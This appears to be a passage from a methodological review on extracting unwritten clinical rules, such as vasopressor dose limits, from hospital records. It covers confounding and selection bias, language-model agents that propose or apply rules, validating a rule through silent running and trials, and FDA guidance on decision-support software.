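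This exclusion can create a new false rule. Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 100 patients just before data collection ends. Sixty have recovered and survive. Thirty are on comfort care and die the same day. The other ten also die that day, after their doctors stopped the drug too early.

| Patients kept in the data | Deaths after stopping | What a program could learn |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40 of 100 (40%) | Stopping is very dangerous |
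| Those left by the three conditions | 0 of 60 (0%) | Stopping is always safe |
| Those without a comfort-care order | 10 of 70 (14%) | Stopping too early carries a risk |

The three conditions filter the data by whether the patient died, so they remove the mistakes along with the comfort-care cases. They also miss patients who died more than a day later and those whose doctors decided never to start a vasopressor.

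Another option is to keep each patient's record up to the comfort-care order and discard the rest. This preserves the earlier decisions, but nobody knows how long those patients would have lived with full treatment, and they were probably sicker than the others. Leaving them out when measuring outcomes would make the remaining outcomes look too good.

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, address a related problem, in which unusually high or low rewards are more likely to be missing. Their method uses the patient's next recorded state to estimate the missing reward. They tested it on 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III after hiding 20% to 80% of the rewards, and its estimates were closer than the other methods' to those from the complete data.

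This method would help less with comfort care. The rewards hidden in the test had occurred, but patients moved to comfort care have no outcome under continued treatment to recover. The method also needs measurements taken after the missing reward, and staff often stop taking blood tests once care turns to comfort. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded confounders can still bias their estimates.

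### Bounds for causes that nobody recorded

When a likely confounder is missing from the data, researchers can at least calculate how strong it would have to be to explain away the estimated effect. This strength is called the E-value. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting an E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, naming specific confounders that might be missing, and comparing the E-value with the strength of the measured confounders.

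The E-value can be much lower for the limit of the confidence interval closest to no effect than for the point estimate. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, use the example of low income and mortality. The risk ratio is 1.27, with an E-value of 1.86. The lower end of the confidence interval is 1.03, with an E-value of only 1.21, so a weak confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

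They also calculate a robustness value, which expresses the same idea as a share of unexplained variation. In their example, a confounder would have to explain at least 7.62% of the unexplained variation in both income and mortality to remove the estimated effect, and even one three times as strong as sex would not do so. For a candidate treatment rule, the SOFA score or lactate would be a better comparison than sex, since doctors' unrecorded impressions of severity could plausibly matter as much as either.

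These calculations do not reveal whether the missing cause exists. Someone who knows the ward has to judge that.

### Natural experiments and randomised trials

In a natural experiment, treatment changes for a reason unrelated to how ill the patients are. If a vasopressin shortage forces a hospital to use norepinephrine alone for two months, researchers can compare patients treated before and during the shortage without knowing every reason for the doctors' usual choices. The comparison fails if something else changes at the same time, such as a winter wave of influenza.

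Suitable events are hard to find. Rhee tried an instrumental variable, which is a factor that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The factor also affected the outcome in other ways, so the result was uninformative. Rhee also considered comparing how outcomes changed over time in different groups, but the groups' trends had differed beforehand.

Inoue and colleagues warn that adding such a factor to the patient characteristics researchers adjust for can increase the bias from unrecorded confounders. Putting the whole record into a program's state is therefore not a safe way to deal with confounding.

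Randomised trials avoid confounding by severity. Doctors may still withdraw care from some patients, but such patients should be about equally common in both groups at the start. Trials are best suited to rules that clinicians disagree about, such as when to add vasopressin. If clinicians avoid a drug because they believe it is dangerous, they can't ethically give it to half their patients to test that belief.

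Records can still help researchers choose whom to enrol in a trial. From the stroke registry, Rhee estimates that the effect of treatment was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and proposes a trial that examines patients by severity. The estimate comes from the same records as the misleading gain, so Rhee treats it as a hypothesis rather than a reason to change treatment.

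## Language-model agents that propose rules, and checks before use

A language model can write a rule as a sentence, such as "avoid sudden changes in the norepinephrine dose", whereas an inferred constraint gives doctors only a number. It can also read clinical notes, where doctors sometimes give their reasons, and use medical knowledge from its training to reject implausible rules. But because of that knowledge, the model may also repeat published guidance that the records do not support, or give a convincing medical reason for a pattern that comes only from how care was documented.

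### Reading the notes

Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built CDR-Agent, which uses a language model to turn notes into facts that a decision rule can use. It is designed for emergency departments, where doctors have little time to recall the many published rules. It applies 15 of these rules to injured patients. One recommends a neck scan if the patient has any of five signs, such as tenderness over the spine or intoxication.

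The software first compares the doctor's note with a description of each rule and selects the rules that match unusually well. A language model then extracts the facts those rules need, and ordinary program code applies the rules. Compared with the language model alone, this method improved accuracy in choosing rules by 56.3% on 400 artificial notes, but by only 8.7% on notes from public datasets.

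In their tests, the researchers assumed that any sign missing from a note was absent. They suggest that in practice clinicians could supply the missing information. A program looking for unwritten rules would need to treat omissions more carefully, because doctors often leave out their reasons. If a doctor withholds heparin from a bleeding patient and the note does not mention the bleeding, assuming there was none would make the decision look like an oversight.

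### How AgentScore builds a checklist

CDR-Agent only applies rules that somebody has already written. AgentScore, which Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) present in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, proposes its own. It produces short checklists that predict an outcome such as death. Each rule that a patient meets adds one point, and the patient is at high risk if

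$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m \ge \tau,$$

where each *r* is 1 if the patient meets that rule and 0 otherwise, and τ is the number of points required.

AgentScore learns from outcome labels, such as whether each patient died, rather than from clinicians' decisions. In one of its eight main tasks, however, the label appears to be whether a patient received a vasopressor, which is a treatment decision. Researchers could adapt the method to find unwritten rules by using more labels of this kind, such as whether a doctor gave less fluid than the guideline recommends.

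GPT-5 first gets a description of the data and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. It then proposes rules in a limited set of forms, including thresholds, ratios, changes over time and simple combinations.

Ordinary code then tests each proposed rule on the patient data. It scores how well the rule ranks patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. For a yes-or-no rule, the score is the average of the proportion it classifies correctly among patients who had the outcome and the proportion among those who didn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the rule "lactate above 4" applies to 60 of the patients who die and 180 of the 900 who survive. The rule correctly classifies 60% of the deaths and 80% of the survivors, so it scores 0.70.

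The code discards rules that score below a low minimum and rules that mostly repeat one it has already kept. To measure repetition, it divides the number of deaths that both rules flag by the number that at least one of them flags. If a second rule flags 50 deaths, including 40 of the 60 that the lactate rule flags, the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57.

Next, a separate language-model agent rejects rules that make no clinical sense, but it cannot add or change rules. Another agent assembles the remaining rules into a checklist, favoring rules about different parts of the body. The code scores the checklist, the agent revises it, and AgentScore keeps the version that does best on patients set aside for validation. The code also chooses τ.

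| Method | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk, a points system with unequal weights | 0.68 |
| Optimal Checklists, which selects from ready-made rules | 0.62 |
| Language model alone, without the tests on data | 0.59 |

The last row is the most informative for rule recovery. Without the tests, the language model used its medical knowledge to produce checklists that were not much better than guessing. The paper's main comparisons don't test removing only the plausibility check, so they don't show how much it contributes.

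An AgentScore checklist learned from cystic fibrosis patients in the UK also predicted risk among Canadian patients better than existing guidelines for lung transplantation did.

Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four of AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk's. They judged AgentScore's closer to the reasoning in guidelines in 85% of the comparisons and easier to use at the bedside in 71%. But Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues told the clinicians to assume that both sets of checklists predicted equally well, and did not ask whether they followed these rules in their own practice. The answers therefore concern the form of the checklists and can't confirm that they contain unwritten rules clinicians already follow.

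### Old guidance and convincing artifacts

The cystic fibrosis checklist gives one point for each of four findings, and two points mean high risk. A patient who can blow out at most 50% of the predicted amount of air in one second gets one point, and a patient who can blow out at most 30% gets a second. The other findings are a fall of at least 15% from the patient's best result in five years and many days of intravenous antibiotics.

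Anyone at or below 30% meets both of the first two conditions and is automatically classed as high risk. The checklist therefore contains the widely used 30% threshold, one of the existing rules the researchers compared it with. That makes sense for a prediction tool, but a hospital looking for unwritten rules would have to recognise that this part was already known.

Comparing each proposal with guidelines and drug labels would catch many restatements. Researchers could also repeat the search with the names of the drugs and measurements hidden. If the model proposes a norepinephrine limit only when the name "norepinephrine" is visible, the idea probably came from its training and not from the records.

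Artifacts are harder to filter out. In the hypothetical ward with selective night tests, the rule "tested at 3 a.m." would score 0.69, almost as high as the lactate rule. A language model could correctly explain that doctors order night tests for patients who worry them, which would make the artifact look like a sound reason for treatment. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that AgentScore may learn rules that reflect documentation patterns.

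The plausibility check could also remove the rules that matter most here. A model trained on published text may rate a local convention as implausible even when there is a good reason for it. Sending such a rule to local clinicians, with a note on why the model flagged it, would be safer than deleting it.

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to learn medical norms from a neurology centre's records from 2016 to 2020. They distinguish what doctors tend to do from what they ought to do. To test whether their software could learn what doctors ought to do, they had it pick out two clinical protocols from a list that also contained 30 control norms. It picked out both and placed little confidence in invalid norms. This test was easier than finding an unwritten rule, because the protocols were already known and on the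 list.

None of these three systems both extracts an unwritten rule from records and has clinicians confirm that they follow it. The Vanderbilt study of dismissed alerts came closer, but only for exceptions to existing alerts.

### Sepsis treatments chosen by estimated value

Language models can also recommend treatments directly. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) combines a model that imitates clinicians with a program that estimates which treatments lead to survival.

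They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the records of 4,043 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Every four hours, the model reads the patient's current measurements as labelled text and gives a probability for each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The system draws eight treatments at random using these probabilities. The second program makes two estimates of each treatment's value, and the system discards treatments whose estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none. It then recommends the remaining treatment with the highest estimated value.

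The chance that the system recommends treatment *a* is

$$\pi(a) = F(a)^8 - F^-(a)^8,$$

where *F*(*a*) is the total probability of *a* and every treatment ranked below it, and *F*⁻(*a*) leaves out *a* itself. Suppose there are only three treatments.

| Treatment | Rank by estimated value | Probability from the language model | Probability after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | 10% | 57% |
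| B | Second | 30% | 41% |
| C | Worst | 60% | 2% |

Selection can therefore make an unusual treatment the most common recommendation. If the second program wrongly ranks a treatment first, the system could recommend it in about 8% of decisions, even when clinicians avoid it for a good reason and give it only 1% of the time.

On 500 test patients, the system's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Survival scores 1 and death −1, with a small discount for each step before the outcome. The estimates combine a model's predictions with a correction from patients whose treatment matched the policy.

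The gain is too large to accept as reported. The test patients' stays averaged about 9.6 steps, so a policy under which everyone survived would score roughly 0.92. A score of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients died, but 15.2% actually did. After weighting, the correction was based on the equivalent of 1.9 of the 500 patients. A version without the check for disagreement scored 1.022, above the maximum possible score of 1.

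The estimated gain also did not come from the language model. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with a simple numerical model trained to copy clinicians, the value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation rose slightly, from 0.685 to 0.711. Qwen3-4B without training on clinicians' decisions scored below the clinicians. Among 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, the system's advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero.

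The system does not use clinical notes, where a language model might add the most. It writes a rationale for each recommendation only after the choice is final, and the model that writes the rationale is not given the estimated values. The researchers trained this model on explanations from another model, not from clinicians. A rationale can help a doctor notice a poor recommendation, but it is not evidence of why the system chose the treatment or why clinicians would choose it.

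### How advice changes doctors' decisions

Clinicians who review a proposed rule as a safeguard can be influenced by the proposal itself. Nagendran and colleagues measured this influence with the AI Clinician. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors saw 16 cases on a computer and chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor. The doctors had no advice for some cases, and for the rest they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation listing the measurements that had mattered most.

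The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour and the vasopressor dose by 0.05 μg/kg/min from what doctors chose without advice. With an explanation, the shifts were 85 mL an hour and 0.05 μg/kg/min, so the explanation had no measurable added effect. Other doctors' prescriptions shifted the doses by 70 mL an hour and 0.04 μg/kg/min, but these differences were not statistically significant.

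Doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness, about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Some said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Because the cases had no agreed correct dose, the study can't show whether the advice improved or worsened decisions. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of skin conditions in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice.

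Reviewers should therefore describe their own practice before they see a candidate rule. A researcher could describe a patient on 0.40 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine whose blood pressure has recovered, and ask how quickly they would lower the dose and why. If several doctors independently describe the same limit, that is better evidence than their agreement with a well-written proposal.

Researchers can also mix false rules into the candidates to measure how often reviewers accept them. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate rules are genuine and reviewers accept 27 of them. If reviewers also accept 60% of the 70 false rules, only 27 of the 69 accepted rules (39%) are genuine, compared with 27 of 34 (79%) if they accept 10% of the false rules.

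### Checking one candidate rule

One possible rule would limit sudden changes in vasopressor dose. In the Constraint Transformer's sepsis data, physicians rarely made large changes, but those data keep only the highest dose in each four-hour window, so a ten-minute peak during an emergency could look like a lasting change. Researchers would first have to restate the rule in terms of individual dose changes from the infusion pump's log, as in the hypothetical rule "do not lower norepinephrine by more than 0.2 μg/kg/min in one step".

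Researchers should next look for a reason that doctors stated at the time. A language model could search the notes for passages such as "pressure fell when we halved the dose, wean slowly", and return each with its author and date. Researchers should remove copied text and count how many doctors gave the reason, rather than how many sentences mention it. They should also ask the model to find support for the opposite rule, which here would favor large reductions. If it makes an equally good case for that rule, its search is not reliable evidence. Where a hospital collects written justifications, these would be easier to interpret than the notes.

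The pattern should then appear at other hospitals and in other years. Hospitals with different pumps are especially useful, because a pump that rejects large changes would produce the same pattern without a clinician's decision. If the limit appears only after a pump update, it is probably an artifact. If it appears at only one hospital and doctors there can explain it, it may be a valid local convention, and the agent should apply it only there.

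Once clinicians recognise a rule, the software can run it silently, recording when it would raise an alert without showing anyone. Suppose it would raise 100 alerts in three months, and reviewers judge that 30 of the dose reductions were mistakes and 70 were justified. In 50 of the justified cases, the patient had moved to comfort care or had dangerously high blood pressure. Adding those two exceptions leaves 50 alerts, of which 30 are correct. The team should test the revised rule on new patients, because it wrote the exceptions to fit these ones. In a counterfactual audit, the team can change only the earlier dose in a record to check that the agent applies the limit as intended.

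Silent running can't show whether patients benefit. A trial could, for example by counting the patients who have an episode of dangerously low blood pressure after a dose reduction. If 20% have one under usual care and the rule lowers this to 15%, the trial needs about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also measure harm from lowering the drug too slowly. Nurses who learn the limit from alerts about one patient may apply it to patients in the usual-care group, so comparing whole units may be better than comparing patients within a unit, although it would take more patients.

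Finally, the rule needs an expiry date, perhaps after a year or when the hospital changes its pumps or guidelines, and a named clinician who must renew it. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) lists managing change over time as one of the five hardest parts of deploying an agent that reads notes at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The team spent more than 80% of its effort on implementation, including validation and governance, and less than 20% on developing the model and its prompts.

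The hospital's newest records alone can't justify renewing the rule. Once alerts discourage large reductions, those reductions become rarer, and a program that learns from the new data will find stronger support for the rule whether or not the rule helps. Leaving the alert off in some units would preserve an independent comparison.

### Asking a question or blocking an order

An agent can use a rule to question an order, asking "This lowers norepinephrine by 0.3 in one step. Is that intended?" and letting the doctor continue. It can also use the same rule to block the order until someone overrides it. Blocking requires much stronger evidence, because the agent's mistakes then delay treatment.

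Of the 50 alerts left after silent running, 30 are about mistakes and 20 are about justified decisions. This example assumes that a question leads doctors to correct half of the mistakes and delay 5% of the justified changes, while a block stops all 50 decisions. It also assumes that delaying a justified change does three times as much harm as a mistake.

| Use of the rule | Mistakes prevented | Justified changes delayed | Net benefit, in mistakes prevented |
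|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 15 | 1 | 15 − 3 = 12 |
| Block | 30 | 20 | 30 − 60 = −30 |

Under these assumptions, the question helps and the block does harm. The block is better only when more than about 85% of the alerts concern mistakes. A rule against a dose 100 times the usual one might meet that standard, since such an order is almost certainly a typing error, but a limit on ordinary dose changes probably would not.

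Questions also have a drawback, because doctors learn to dismiss them when interruptions are frequent. But doctors' answers can reveal exceptions missing from a rule, whereas blocking the order would hide those exceptions if the doctor gave up on it.

### US guidance on showing the basis of advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which functions a 2016 law exempts from this regulation. The guidance replaced a 2022 version that some critics thought imposed unnecessary conditions, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

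To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as continuous readings from a monitor. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. And it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

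For the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed. According to the full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the output should also give relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites fails this criterion because doctors can't see which inputs it used, how the cases were distributed between sites or which variables influenced the advice.

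For a recovered rule, the agent would need to show the doctor more than a fluent rationale. It might also show that the limit comes from dose changes at three hospitals, that it excludes patients on comfort care, and that this patient's last recorded blood pressure is an hour old.

Even a full explanation would probably not exempt a limit on vasopressor changes from regulation as a device. FDA considers that doctors making urgent decisions don't have time to review the basis of advice and are more likely to rely too heavily on software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on the new text, lists a sepsis alarm as a device for this reason. It would also be hard to argue that blocking an order supports a doctor's judgement.

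Whether software is exempt also depends on the source of its rules. Software that warns of a drug interaction can be exempt if it relies on approved labels or peer-reviewed sources. The guidance treats a tool differently if nobody can verify that its information comes from "well-understood and accepted sources". A rule found only in one hospital's records would have difficulty meeting that standard until someone validated and published it. Software that counts as a device is not prohibited, but it is subject to FDA's device requirements.

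FDA has not settled its approach to newer systems. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI, and the paper drew hundreds of comments, as Reuter reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Factors in the proposed framework include how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). On both counts, an agent that blocks a vasopressor order would need closer scrutiny than one that asks about it.

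Many recovered rules would come from hospitals that build and use their own software. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that such models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.
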